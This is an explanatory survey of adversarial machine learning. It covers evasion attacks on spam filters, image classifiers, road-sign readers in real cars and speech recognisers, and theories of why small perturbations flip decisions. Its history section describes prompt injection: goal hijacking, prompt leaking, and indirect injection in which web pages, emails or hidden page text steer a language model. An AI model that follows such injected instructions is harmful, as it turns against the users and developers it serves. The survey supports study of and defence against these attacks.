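# Evasion attacks on machine-learning models and publicly available prompt injection tools

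## Attacks on a deployed model's inputs

In an evasion attack, the attacker causes a trained machine-learning model to make a wrong decision by changing its input, without altering the model itself. For example, a spammer might reword an advertisement until it gets through a filter, or someone might put stickers on a stop sign that lead a car's vision system to read it as a speed limit sign. Prompt injection is a related attack on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The attacker supplies text that makes the model follow the attacker's instructions instead of those of its developer or user. Free programs can send such text to a model automatically and report which attempts appeared to work.

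Evasion and prompt injection both belong to adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on learning systems and defences against them. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sets out a common vocabulary for the field. Vassilev and colleagues counted more than 11,354 papers in the field between 2021 and July 2024.

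### How a classifier decides

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes. A spam filter is a simple example with two classes, spam and legitimate. It turns an email into a list of numbers called features, such as how often each word from a fixed vocabulary occurs. It then computes a single score from the features and compares it with a threshold. Biggio, Corona and colleagues, in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2013, posted online in 2017), write the score as $g(x)$, where $x$ stands for the features, and set the threshold at zero. An email that scores below zero is classified as legitimate, and any other email as spam. All possible emails that score exactly zero form the decision boundary.

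Suppose a spam filter starts every email at −1 point, adds 2 for each "prize" and 1.5 for each "free", and subtracts 0.8 for each "meeting". An email with one "prize" and two uses of "free" scores −1 + 2 + 3 = 4 and goes to the spam folder. If the sender adds "meeting" to the footer six times, the score falls to 4 − 4.8 = −0.8 and the email reaches the inbox, though a human reader would still see the same advertisement.

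Training sets the filter's weights, which are the points it gives each word. The developer gathers emails that people have labelled and chooses a loss, a number that grows as the filter's scores disagree more with the labels. Training then changes the weights in small steps to reduce the loss. The gradient gives the direction of each step. It lists, for each quantity that could be changed, how fast the result would rise if that quantity rose slightly.

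An attacker can run the same calculation but hold the weights fixed and change the email. For the filter above, the gradient of the score is the list of weights (2, 1.5 and −0.8), so adding another "meeting" always helps the spammer. In a neural network, a classifier with layers of simple arithmetic units, the gradient varies with the input, so the attacker has to recompute it after each small change.

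Biggio and colleagues pointed out that a spammer gains little from an email that barely crosses the boundary, since the operator could catch it by moving the threshold slightly. Their attacker therefore looks for the lowest score within a budget, which is the maximum distance allowed between the original input and the altered one. In spam filtering, the budget might be the number of words changed, because the message must keep its meaning to be useful to the spammer. The difference between the original and altered inputs is called the perturbation, and the altered input is called an adversarial example. When a model has thousands of features, tiny changes to each can add up to a large change in the score.

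### Tampering with inputs and tampering with training data

A spammer can also corrupt the filter during training, which is called poisoning. If enough misleading emails get into the training data, the filter's weights will be wrong. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a survey of ten years of research, distinguishes poisoning, which happens during training, from evasion, which manipulates the inputs to a trained classifier. Vassilev and colleagues add that a training-time attacker may control the labels, the model's parameters or the learning algorithm's code as well as the data.

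An operator who discovers poisoning can restore a clean copy of the filter, but that doesn't help against evasion, which works on clean filters. Backdoor attacks require access to both the training data and the model's inputs. The attacker plants a pattern in the training data and later puts the same pattern into an input to trigger the planted behaviour. Some attacks on a finished model are not evasion. For example, some attackers query a model to reconstruct its training data, regardless of whether its decisions are right.

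When a model has more than two classes, the attacker also has to choose what kind of error to cause. *Wild Patterns* distinguishes error-generic evasion, where any wrong class will do, from error-specific evasion, where the attacker wants a particular one. Making a stop sign unrecognisable is error-generic, while making it pass for a speed limit sign is error-specific and usually harder.

### What the attacker can see

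White-box access means the attacker can see the model's parameters (for the spam filter, its weights) and so can compute the gradient exactly. Vassilev and colleagues use the term more broadly, for full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture. Few real attackers know that much, but researchers test against such an attacker to learn how a system holds up in the worst case.

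Black-box access means that the attacker can only send inputs and read outputs, so the method of attack depends on what the outputs contain. If the filter returns its score, the attacker can add one "meeting", watch the score drop from 4 to 3.2, and infer the weight of that word. Repeated probing gives an estimate of the gradient, and an attack that relies on this estimate is score-based. A filter that returns only "spam" or "legitimate" is harder to probe, since most single changes don't alter the label. A decision-based attack uses only these labels. One method starts from an input that already gets the wrong label and moves along the decision boundary, where small changes do flip the label, to find a version closer to the original. The main burden is the number of queries, and Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000.

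The attacker can also train a substitute model, attack it with white-box methods, and try the resulting adversarial examples on the real target. This works to the extent that adversarial examples transfer between models. Biggio and colleagues simulated two attackers, and the weaker one used this method. That attacker knew which features the target used and what type of classifier it was, but did not have its weights or training data. Vassilev and colleagues call this level of knowledge, which lies between white-box and black-box, grey-box.

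The same levels of access apply to language models. Some developers publish their models' weights, which gives everyone white-box access. Others sell access to a service that returns text, sometimes with word probabilities. A reported success rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the attacker could see.

### Predictive and generative AI

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks separately for predictive and generative AI. Predictive AI assigns labels or numbers to inputs, as the spam filter does, while generative AI produces text, images or other content. They list evasion under predictive AI, with poisoning and privacy attacks. Under generative AI they list poisoning again, along with direct prompting attacks, in which the attacker is the system's main user, and indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker is someone else.

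The attacker's possible goals differ between predictive and generative AI. Evasion violates integrity by making the system produce a wrong output that suits the attacker. Indirect prompt injection can do this too, but it can also expose private data or make the system unusable, for example by giving it a very long task. For generative AI, Vassilev and colleagues add misuse, a goal with no counterpart in predictive AI, where the attacker wants the model to produce something its owner has tried to prevent. A spam filter can do little worse than misfile an email, but a language model may have access to a company's documents, and an agent (a language model that can use tools) may be able to send messages or change files.

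This division is based on the type of system, but some attacks fit both categories. Generative models can do predictive work, as Vassilev and colleagues note. If a company used a language model as its spam filter, a spam message that instructed the model to approve it would be both evasion and prompt injection. The taxonomy lists one attack on chatbots among its evasion attacks on text. It also describes gradient-guided searches for hostile prompts that closely resemble the older searches for adversarial images.

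### Who attacks whom

The names of the attacks are easier to keep apart by asking who writes the hostile input and who stands to lose from it.

| Attack | Who writes the hostile input | Who stands to lose | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Anyone who can submit or alter an input | The classifier's operator and the people who rely on it | A spammer pads an advertisement with harmless words |
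| Jailbreak | The user | The model's developer, whose rules the user wants to break | A user tries to obtain an answer that the model should refuse |
| Direct prompt injection | The user | The developer of the application, whose instructions the user overrides | A customer makes a shop's chatbot reveal its hidden instructions |
| Indirect prompt injection | A third party, through a web page, email or file | Usually the user | A web page makes an assistant summarise it falsely |

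Jailbreaks and direct prompt injection overlap because one message can both break the model developer's rules and override an application's instructions. Vassilev and colleagues treat both as direct prompting attacks and reserve "direct prompt injection" for cases where the user's text is combined with instructions from a more trusted party, such as the application's designer. Usage was looser in early 2023, when *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) applied "prompt injection" to users bypassing content restrictions as well as to users extracting an application's instructions. Interpreting results from that period requires checking which attacks the researchers counted.

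The distinction between direct and indirect injection matters more because it changes how an operator can respond. An operator can suspend a user who repeatedly attacks a chatbot directly. In an indirect attack, the user has done nothing wrong and is often the victim, and the attacker may not have an account to suspend.

### From spam filters to chatbots

The early targets were spam filters. At a conference in January 2004, John Graham-Cumming showed that one learning filter could be used to find which words to add to an email so that another would accept it. Dalvi and colleagues in 2004, and Lowd and Meek in 2005, studied the problem formally. This work dealt with linear classifiers, which add up weighted features as the invented filter above does, and some closely related ones, so it left open whether more complicated classifiers were also vulnerable.

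In 2013, Biggio and colleagues tested evasion attacks on detectors of malicious PDF files. They took 500 malicious and 500 harmless files, described each by counts of the keywords that mark its internal structure, and allowed the attacker only to add keywords, since removing content can break a file. The detectors were set so that they wrongly flagged 0.5% of harmless files. An attacker with full knowledge of a linear detector almost always evaded it after adding 5 to 10 keywords. An attacker who had to train a substitute detector on 100 files did only slightly worse.

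Neural networks at first looked much more robust in this experiment, largely because the initial attack failed. Their scores hardly changed over large regions, so the gradient was close to zero and the search stopped almost immediately. Biggio and colleagues then changed the search to also favour inputs resembling known harmless files, and the networks became considerably easier to evade.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) brought the problem to image recognition in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* and coined the term "adversarial examples". For every network and image they tried, they found a hard-to-see change that made the network misclassify the image. In one set of photographs, the network classified every altered version as an ostrich. On handwritten digits, deliberately chosen changes reduced accuracy to zero, while much stronger random noise, which made the digits hardly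 readable, still left 51% of them correctly classified.

Szegedy and colleagues also found that examples made for one network could fool others, including networks trained on different data. An attacker could not count on this, because in the paper's digit experiments the receiving model misclassified anywhere from 2% to 87% of the altered images, depending on the pair of models.

Prompt injection became widely known in September 2022, when Riley Goodside posted examples on Twitter in which OpenAI's language model GPT-3 was asked to translate a piece of text. The text contained an instruction to write something else, and the model followed it. Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, discussed the examples a day later and popularized the name. The phrase had already appeared on Twitter in May, the same month that the security firm Preamble privately reported the flaw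 to OpenAI. Hackaday (2022), a technology site, compared the attack to SQL injection, an older technique in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command.

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection in that a system treats data as instructions, but the defense against SQL injection carries over less well. Programmers can keep form entries separate from database commands, while a language model receives instructions and data in one sequence. Within days of the first post, Willison wrote in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (2022) that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had "no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection".

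That November, Perez and Ribeiro (2022) developed a method from such demonstrations in *Ignore Previous Prompt*. They distinguished goal hijacking, where the attacker replaces the application's task with another, from prompt leaking, where the attacker extracts the application's instructions. They also released PromptInject, a program that assembles hostile prompts from interchangeable parts. Simple handwritten inputs worked against GPT-3, which they described as the most widely deployed language model at the time, and they concluded that attackers with little skill could exploit it.

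In all of this work, the attacker typed directly into the model. In February 2023, Greshake and colleagues introduced indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker places instructions in web pages, emails or code that an application fetches for the model to read. Anyone who can write to those sources can try to steer the model. They demonstrated attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat, on code-completion tools and on their own test applications that used GPT-4. In Bing Chat's browser sidebar, instructions on a page affected the model even when the person reading the page could not see them. They argued that prompt injection requires less technical skill and money than earlier attacks on machine learning, and almost no knowledge of the model. Their demonstrations showed that the attack was possible on these systems but did not measure how often it would succeed.

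## Why a small change can flip a classifier's decision

Szegedy and colleagues fooled a network with changes that people can hardly see, while much stronger random noise often left its answers correct. Researchers have proposed several explanations, and testing them requires an exact definition of a small change.

### What counts as small

Write $f(x)$ for the class that a model assigns to an input $x$. An adversarial example is an altered input $x+d$ for which

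$$f(x+d) \neq f(x) \quad \text{and} \quad \|d\| \leq \varepsilon.$$

Here $d$ is the perturbation, $\|d\|$ is its size, and $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) is the attacker's budget. If the attacker wants a particular class $t$, the first condition becomes $f(x+d) = t$.

This definition compares two predictions, regardless of which is correct. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino et al., 2026) discusses two alternatives, which compare the new prediction with the true class of either the altered input or the original. All three definitions nearly agree when the model is accurate and the change is too small to alter the true class. The choice matters more in proofs. For instance, a perfect classifier cannot have adversarial examples if they must be errors about the altered input.

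Researchers usually measure the size of a change $d$ in one of two ways. The max norm, $\|d\|_\infty$, is the largest change to any single number in the input. The Euclidean norm, $\|d\|_2$, is the straight-line distance between the original and changed inputs, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers, each between 0 (dark) and 1 (bright). Changing one of them from 0 to 1 has size 1 on both measures. Changing all of them by 0.02 has a max norm of 0.02 but a Euclidean norm of about 1.1.

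Neither the Euclidean norm nor the max norm matches what people notice. A photograph shifted one pixel to the left looks the same, but its pixel values change a lot along every edge, so both norms of the change are large. A black dot added to a white wall is easy to see, yet the Euclidean norm of that change can be smaller. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used the max norm as a stand-in for visual similarity and left better measures to future research.

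### How small changes add up

Suppose a linear classifier has 10,000 inputs and every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. The attacker may move each input by at most 0.01. If the attacker raises the inputs with positive weights and lowers those with negative weights, all by the full 0.01, each move adds 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 to the score. Together, the 10,000 moves add 1.

Random noise makes a poor attack because most of its effects on the score cancel. If the attacker picks the sign of each input's change at random, the sum of 10,000 signs typically lands about √10,000 = 100 away from zero, so the score shifts by about 100 × 0.0001 = 0.01. The deliberate perturbation is the same size on either measure but moves the score 100 times as far.

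Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave the general form of this argument in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. If a classifier has $n$ inputs and its weights have an average size of $m$, an attacker who can change each input by up to $\varepsilon$ (a max-norm limit) can shift the score by $\varepsilon m n$. The shift therefore grows with the number of inputs, even though the limit on each input stays the same. They tested this on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. Moving every pixel by 0.25, in the direction set by the sign of its weight, raised the error rate to 99%, although people can still read such digits easily.

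Whether a shift of 1 changes the decision depends on how far ordinary inputs score from the threshold. If that distance also grows with the number of input values, a larger input gives the attacker no advantage. The arithmetic shows that small changes can add up, but not that their total exceeds this distance in trained classifiers.

### Two ways to use the gradient

A neural network has no single weight for each input, but over short distances its gradient plays the same role. Goodfellow and colleagues used this in the fast gradient sign method:

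$$d = \varepsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

$J$ is the loss, $\theta$ the model's parameters, and $y$ the correct label. The sign function keeps only the sign of each entry in the gradient $\nabla_x J$, so each input value moves by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that increases the loss. With $\varepsilon = 0.25$, this single step made a deep network misclassify 89.4% of handwritten digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. Training similar networks on digits with random noise of the same size barely helped. Their error rates under attack were 86.2% and 90.4%, depending on the type of noise.

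A network's gradient changes as the input moves, so one large step can miss better perturbations nearby. Projected gradient descent repeats the sign step with a smaller step size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient each time:

$$x_{k+1} = \Pi\left(x_k + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(\theta, x_k, y)\right)\right)$$

The projection $\Pi$ brings the result back within the size limit. With the max norm, if an input has moved more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value, $\Pi$ resets it to the nearest allowed value.

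To check how much the outcome depends on the starting point, Mądry and colleagues ran the search from 100,000 random points within the limit for each of several images. The searches ended at very different perturbations, but the final losses were nearly the same. They conjectured, but did not prove, that no attack using only gradients would do much better. A failed search doesn't show that an image has no adversarial examples.

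### Local linearity

Szegedy and colleagues guessed that adversarial examples are extremely rare but lie close to almost every image, much as every real number has a rational number close to it. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed a simpler explanation. Engineers build networks from nearly linear parts because these are easier to train, so over short distances a network behaves much like a linear classifier and has the same weakness.

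In one experiment, researchers moved an image of a digit steadily along the direction given by the sign method and recorded the network's score for each class. The scores changed in nearly straight lines, and the network kept giving wrong answers over a wide range of distances. Adversarial examples therefore fill broad regions, so an attacker needs only roughly the right direction rather than one exact point.

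Local linearity could also explain why adversarial examples transfer between models. If different networks all resemble the linear classifier that fits their training data, they should make similar mistakes. Goodfellow and colleagues gave adversarial examples made for a deep network to a linear model and to a radial basis function network, which responds strongly only to inputs near certain stored points. When the deep network and the linear model both misclassified an example, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. For the deep network and the radial basis function network, the figure was 54.3%.

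Local linearity is not the whole explanation, because networks are not linear enough. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, point out that attacks using repeated steps work better than those using a single step, which suggests that curvature matters. Mądry and colleagues found successful perturbations that pointed partly against the gradient at the original image. Local linearity also doesn't explain why networks are so sensitive to changes that people ignore.

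### Predictive but fragile features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that the changes people ignore contain useful information. They define a feature as any number computed from the input, such as how furry an animal looks. With two classes labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature $h$ is useful if it correlates with the label, meaning that the average of $y \cdot h(x)$ is above zero. It is robust if this correlation remains under the worst perturbation within the budget. A non-robust feature is useful on ordinary images, but an attacker can reverse its correlation with the label. Standard training rewards only accuracy, so the network learns both kinds.

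The main experiment in "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The researchers took a photograph of, say, a dog, altered it slightly until a trained network classified it as a cat, and labelled it "cat". They did this to the whole training set and trained a new network on the result. To a person, the new labels look wrong. When the target classes were chosen at random, the new network still classified 63.3% of unaltered test photographs correctly, compared with 95.3% after ordinary training and 10% for guessing.

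A stricter version used a fixed rule, such as labelling every perturbed dog a cat. A network that relied on fur and ears would then learn to call dogs cats and would fail on real photographs. The new network still classified 43.7% of real photographs correctly, so the perturbations must have carried information that helps to classify real images. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) repeated the random version on medical images and reports that such information is ubiquitous in them too.

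Ilyas and colleagues also altered the training images to keep only the features that an already robust network used. Ordinary training on these images produced a fairly robust network, which suggests that vulnerability depends on the data as well as the training method. Shared features may also explain why attacks transfer between networks. Of five network designs, those that learned best from the mislabelled photographs were also fooled most often by attacks made for the original network.

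Some adversarial examples don't fit this account. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran constructed perturbations from which a new network learns nothing useful about real images. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs" and separates them from attacks that use non-robust features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes whether patterns extracted from supervised models, which learn from labelled examples, count as useful features. The relabelling experiment shows that many perturbations contain useful information, but it cannot show that every attack depends on it.

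### Too little training data

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves that a classifier can need far more training examples to resist attacks than to be accurate. In the paper's model, each input is a class average plus random noise, and a single example is enough for 99% accuracy. Resisting changes of a fixed maximum size to each of an input's $n$ features takes $\sqrt{n}$ times as many examples, ignoring constants and a logarithmic factor, whatever the learning method.

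In a made-up case, each example has 10,000 features, and each feature averages +1 or −1 in one class and the opposite in the other, with noise of typical size 5. A classifier uses one example from the first class as its weights. Most of each weight is noise, but this noise is unrelated to the noise in new examples, so its effects largely cancel. A new example from the first class scores about 10,000, give or take 2,600, and the classifier is almost always right.

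An attacker, however, can move every input in the direction that pushes the score toward the other class, so even the noise in the weights adds to the shift. The weights have an average size of about 4, so moving each of the 10,000 inputs by 0.5 shifts the score by 0.5 × 4 × 10,000 = 20,000 and flips the decision. If the classifier averages 100 examples instead, the noise in the weights shrinks to 0.5 and their average size to about 1. The same attack shifts the score by only 5,000, which is too little to flip the decision.

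Schmidt and colleagues found a similar gap on CIFAR-10 using adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked images. The network classified almost all the attacked training images correctly, but only 47% of attacked test images, compared with about 87% of unaltered test images.

Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026) proved in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* that robust learning needs no more examples than ordinary learning, apart from a constant factor, if the number of examples must suffice for any data distribution. This result and the one from Schmidt and colleagues can both hold because Schmidt and colleagues chose data on which ordinary learning is unusually easy. On harder data, a linear classifier with 10,000 inputs can need on the order of 10,000 examples, far more than the about 100 at issue in Schmidt and colleagues' model. Hanneke and Shaeiri's method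 also combines the votes of models trained on different subsets of the data, instead of relying on a single model.

In practice, more training data seems to improve robustness slowly. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compared image models and found that the success rate across a range of attacks fell by 3.16 percentage points for each tenfold increase in training images. On that trend, going from a million images to a billion would lower the success rate from about 37% to 27%. Models trained on more data also tended to be larger, so some of this improvement may be due to size.

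### Distances in high dimensions

Another explanation is that adversarial examples follow from the geometry of high-dimensional spaces, where each number in the input is one dimension. *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) considers points spread evenly over a sphere and gives an upper limit on the average distance from a point to the nearest misclassified point. This limit depends on the classifier's error rate, not on how the classifier works.

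Two random points on a sphere of radius 1 in 10,000 dimensions are about 1.41 apart. But if a classifier gets just 1% of the sphere wrong, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about 0.023. This is because almost every point on such a sphere has a coordinate close to zero in any given direction. So even if all the errors lie in a single cap on one side, most points are just outside its edge.

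This limit does not apply to a classifier with no errors. The experiments behind the theorem used two spheres, one inside the other. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) constructs a nearly perfect robust classifier for telling them apart, but standard networks have great difficulty learning such a classifier when the number of dimensions is large.

*Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) extends the argument to perfect classifiers. It treats inputs as points in a cube, where every number lies between 0 and 1, and assumes that the classifier assigns less than half of the cube to the class in question. A random point of the class is then either already misclassified or has an adversarial example within Euclidean distance $\varepsilon$, with probability at least

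$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}.$$

$U$ is the highest density of the class anywhere in the cube. For a class spread evenly over the cube, $U = 1$, and a budget of 1 is enough for more than 99% of points. That budget is small in 10,000 dimensions, where two random points are about 41 apart. The corresponding bound for the max norm becomes useless in high dimensions.

Real images are not spread evenly, though. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated how much of the cube each class of photographs fills and found that the fraction shrinks at least exponentially as the number of pixels grows. $U$ is then so large that the bound falls below zero and guarantees nothing. They also trained 192 networks on the same pictures at four resolutions, from 64 by 64 to 400 by 400 pixels, and found that attacks needed a smaller average change per pixel at higher resolutions. High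 dimension seems to help attackers in practice, but the theorems don't explain why, and the cause may lie in the networks' design.

Human vision also handles high-dimensional images, but the perturbations that fool networks don't fool people. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore concludes that sphere geometry alone is unlikely to explain practical adversarial examples.

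Salvatore and colleagues proposed that how easily a small change can flip a network's decision depends on the dimension of the set of images it confidently assigns to a class. They started from random noise and adjusted it until a network was more than 90% confident that it showed, for example, a cat. With an ordinary network, the results still looked like noise and varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions. Real CIFAR-10 photographs of one class varied in only about 10. If the network's "cat" region extends in nearly every dimension, every photograph of a dog is close to it.

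Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had lower-dimensional classes, although even in the most robust networks the classes had about 250 dimensions. This is a correlation, and the search method may strengthen it. Each search starts from noise and stops at the first confident result, so a network that needs only a small change to the noise will also produce widely scattered images.

### Interference inside the network

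Two recent studies examined whether the cause lies in how networks store information. Networks seem to represent concepts as directions in the space of their internal values. A layer with 20 values has room for only 20 directions at right angles, but it can store 100 concepts if their directions overlap, which is called superposition. This works as long as few concepts are active at once, because activating one also slightly changes the readings for others. An attacker can slightly activate many irrelevant concepts so that their combined interference changes the decision.

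In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested this in small networks that had to store 100 features in 20 hidden units. Networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, and adversarial training reduced superposition. Robust versions of ResNet18, a standard image classifier, also showed signs of less superposition. However, Gorton and Lewis could measure superposition only indirectly in ResNet18, and they had no way to change it directly to see whether robustness would change as a result.

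Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested linear networks on an artificial task in which they could compute the true class of any altered input. When the network had fewer internal dimensions than classes, attacks succeeded and closely followed the direction predicted from the overlaps. When it had one dimension per class, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples, because every change that flipped the prediction also changed the true class. Since both networks were linear, linearity alone cannot be the cause. For an attack to succeed, the weights must also respond to something other than what determines the true class.

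The overlaps also affected how often attacks transferred between networks. Correlations in the training data pushed separately trained networks towards the same arrangement of directions. The transfer rate rose from 5% with uncorrelated data to 98% with strongly correlated data.

The evidence from image classifiers is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues compressed the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two dimensions and compared the effect of attacks on each class with the effect predicted from the overlaps. The correlation was 0.89 with two dimensions but 0.16 with ten. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary. Their account predicts that attacks activate concepts in combinations that natural images don't produce. Consistent with this, *GeoDetect* (2026) reports that attacks on models that link images with text pushed the internal representations into directions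 that clean images rarely use.

### Which explanations are compatible

Local linearity is compatible with all the other explanations. It explains how small changes add up along a direction, while the others address why the network is sensitive to that direction or why errors lie so close to the original input.

More training examples should remove a network's sensitivity to noise left over from a small training set, but if the network relies on fragile features that do predict the label, more examples will confirm them. The relabelling experiment is good evidence that some of these features are predictive, and the slow improvement with larger datasets is what one would expect if data shortage were only part of the problem.

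The superposition and fragile-feature accounts overlap, but they explain the weakness differently. Ilyas and colleagues attribute a feature's fragility to the data, while Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on how each network stores it. Gorton and Lewis suggest that superposition could also explain the relabelling result, since perturbations that work through interference would still carry traces of useful features. All of these accounts conflict with the strongest geometric claim, that every classifier must be vulnerable, because each describes conditions under which a classifier could be robust.

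Several causes may operate in the same network. Stevinson and colleagues note that an attack exploits whichever weakness requires the smallest change to the input, so removing one cause may only force the attacker to make a slightly larger change.

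## Evasion attacks outside the laboratory

Companies that sell AI products usually keep their models' weights secret, so most attackers have to rely on transfer from a substitute model or on repeated queries. The altered input may also have to work as a physical object, a sound or a running program.

### Transfer and queries

In a transfer attack, all the computation happens on the attacker's machine, so the target's operator sees nothing until the finished input arrives. Success rates vary widely. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) examined three published attacks that stop image models from recognising traffic signs. In the original studies, the attacks succeeded 18.9%, 46.1% and 89.8% of the time against academic models other than those used to design them.

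Transfer has also worked against commercial services. *ATLAS* (2026), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by the US non-profit MITRE, includes a 2020 project in which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, built an imitation of commercial translation services from their public outputs. Adversarial examples made on the imitation then caused Google Translate and Systran Translate to change chosen words and drop sentences.

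People who know the subject can do well in a query attack even without an algorithm. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, 2022) studied a 2021 contest in which teams altered phishing pages (fake login pages that steal passwords) to get them past a black-box classifier. The winning team used 320 queries and the third-placed team used 608. Apruzzese and colleagues found that both relied only on their own expertise. The winners submitted their solution last and the third-placed team submitted first, so an attack that uses few queries can still take a lot of human work.

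Many real systems are hard to query. Facebook's spam filter, which Apruzzese and colleagues also described, has several layers, the first of which are meant to block high-volume attacks such as repeated queries. The filter's decision depends on several layers and arrives after a delay, so a spammer can't easily tell which change affected it. Cars are even harder to query. Wang and colleagues found that the cars they tested didn't continuously show drivers what the camera detected. If an attacker learns only one thing each time they drive past a sign, they would need 320 drives to make 320 queries.

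### Stickers on road signs

The best-known physical attack targets stop signs and was described by Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017). A digital attack can change every pixel of an image by an invisible amount, but a sticker covers only the sign, and a camera must be able to detect it. A printer must also be able to reproduce its colours, and it must work across the range of distances and angles from which a passing car's camera might view the sign. Eykholt and colleagues therefore photographed signs under many conditions and searched for one pattern that worked well on average across the photographs. They shaped it to look like graffiti, which people tend to ignore.

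The researchers built the two classifiers they attacked and had white-box access to both. The first recognised 17 kinds of US road sign with 91% accuracy. In the stationary tests, they photographed a stop sign from 15 positions between 5 and 40 feet away. An attempt succeeded only if the classifier classified the altered sign as a 45 mph speed limit and the unaltered sign correctly from the same position. A set of black and white stickers succeeded from all 15 positions, and another set that spelled out words succeeded from 10.

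The researchers then drove towards the sign at up to 20 mph, filming with a phone, and tested every tenth frame. The black and white stickers succeeded in 84.8% of these frames. Similar stickers made for the second classifier, which was trained mostly on German signs, succeeded from 80% of the stationary positions and in 87.5% of the video frames.

These rates depended on the researchers cropping each picture by hand so that the altered sign lined up with the clean one. With partly random cropping, the success rates fell to 70% and 60%, although the classifiers still gave some wrong answer at least 90% of the time. A car also has to find the sign in the scene before it can classify it. Programs that do both are called object detectors. According to *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019), Lu and colleagues showed that these signs did not fool the best object detectors of the time. Eykholt and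 colleagues replied that an improved version of their method did fool an object detector. They left black-box attacks as an open question.

### The same attacks on commercial cars

Wang and colleagues, who presented their results in February 2025, tried this on real cars. They borrowed or rented four different cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years, all from leading brands in the US. They then recreated three attacks, including the one by Eykholt and colleagues, using two publicly available substitute models. One car read only stop signs, two read only speed limit signs and one read both, which gave 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and substitute model. The researchers tested each combination three times, driving at 5 mph on an empty rooftop car park in the afternoon sun.

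The attacks failed every time in 28 of the 30 combinations. In the other two, which involved the same car, they hid a stop sign every time. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers' transfer tests. Those tests also poorly predicted which attacks would work. The method of Eykholt and colleagues had the lowest transfer rate between academic models but accounted for one of the two successes, while the method with the highest rate failed on every car.

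One possible reason is that some cars store the signs they detect in memory. Wang and colleagues placed a sign in view of each parked car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still acted as though the sign were there. An attack that makes such a car detect a nonexistent sign has to succeed only once, whereas an attack that hides a real sign has to succeed at every moment when the car might detect it.

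An attack's success rate at a single detection can differ greatly from its success rate over a whole pass. Suppose a car gets ten independent chances to detect a sign. An attack that hides the sign 90% of the time at each chance will keep it hidden for the whole pass only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). A fake sign that fools the car 10% of the time at each chance will register at least once in about 65% of passes. When Wang and colleagues took memory into account, some hiding attacks with published success rates of roughly 50% to 90% dropped to 6.6% or less, even with white-box access.

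But memory can't be the whole explanation, because the one car without it resisted all six attempts to hide a stop sign, and both successes were against a car that had it. Many of the attacks probably failed to transfer. The test also covered only one speed and one kind of weather, so the 6.67% doesn't estimate how often an attack would work on ordinary roads.

Some newer driving systems use vision-language models, which take in camera images and reason about them in text. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (2026) sets up a common test for such systems in CARLA, a driving simulator, where the model's decisions affect what its camera sees next. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) examines whether a printed pattern designed for one of these models also works on others. Simulation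 lets researchers study crashes safely, but it leaves out printing errors and the quirks of real cameras, two of the things that make physical attacks difficult.

### Hidden commands in sound

Speech recognition at first looked harder to attack than image recognition. Before 2018, attacks that aimed for a particular transcription could at best replace a phrase with one that sounded similar. Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, removed that limit for DeepSpeech, a speech-to-text neural network. They could make it transcribe music as speech or ignore speech.

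These attacks worked on audio files fed directly into the model. A recording played through a loudspeaker also picks up echoes and background noise before it reaches the microphone. In *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019) noted that existing attacks failed when played aloud and that people could easily hear the changes to the audio.

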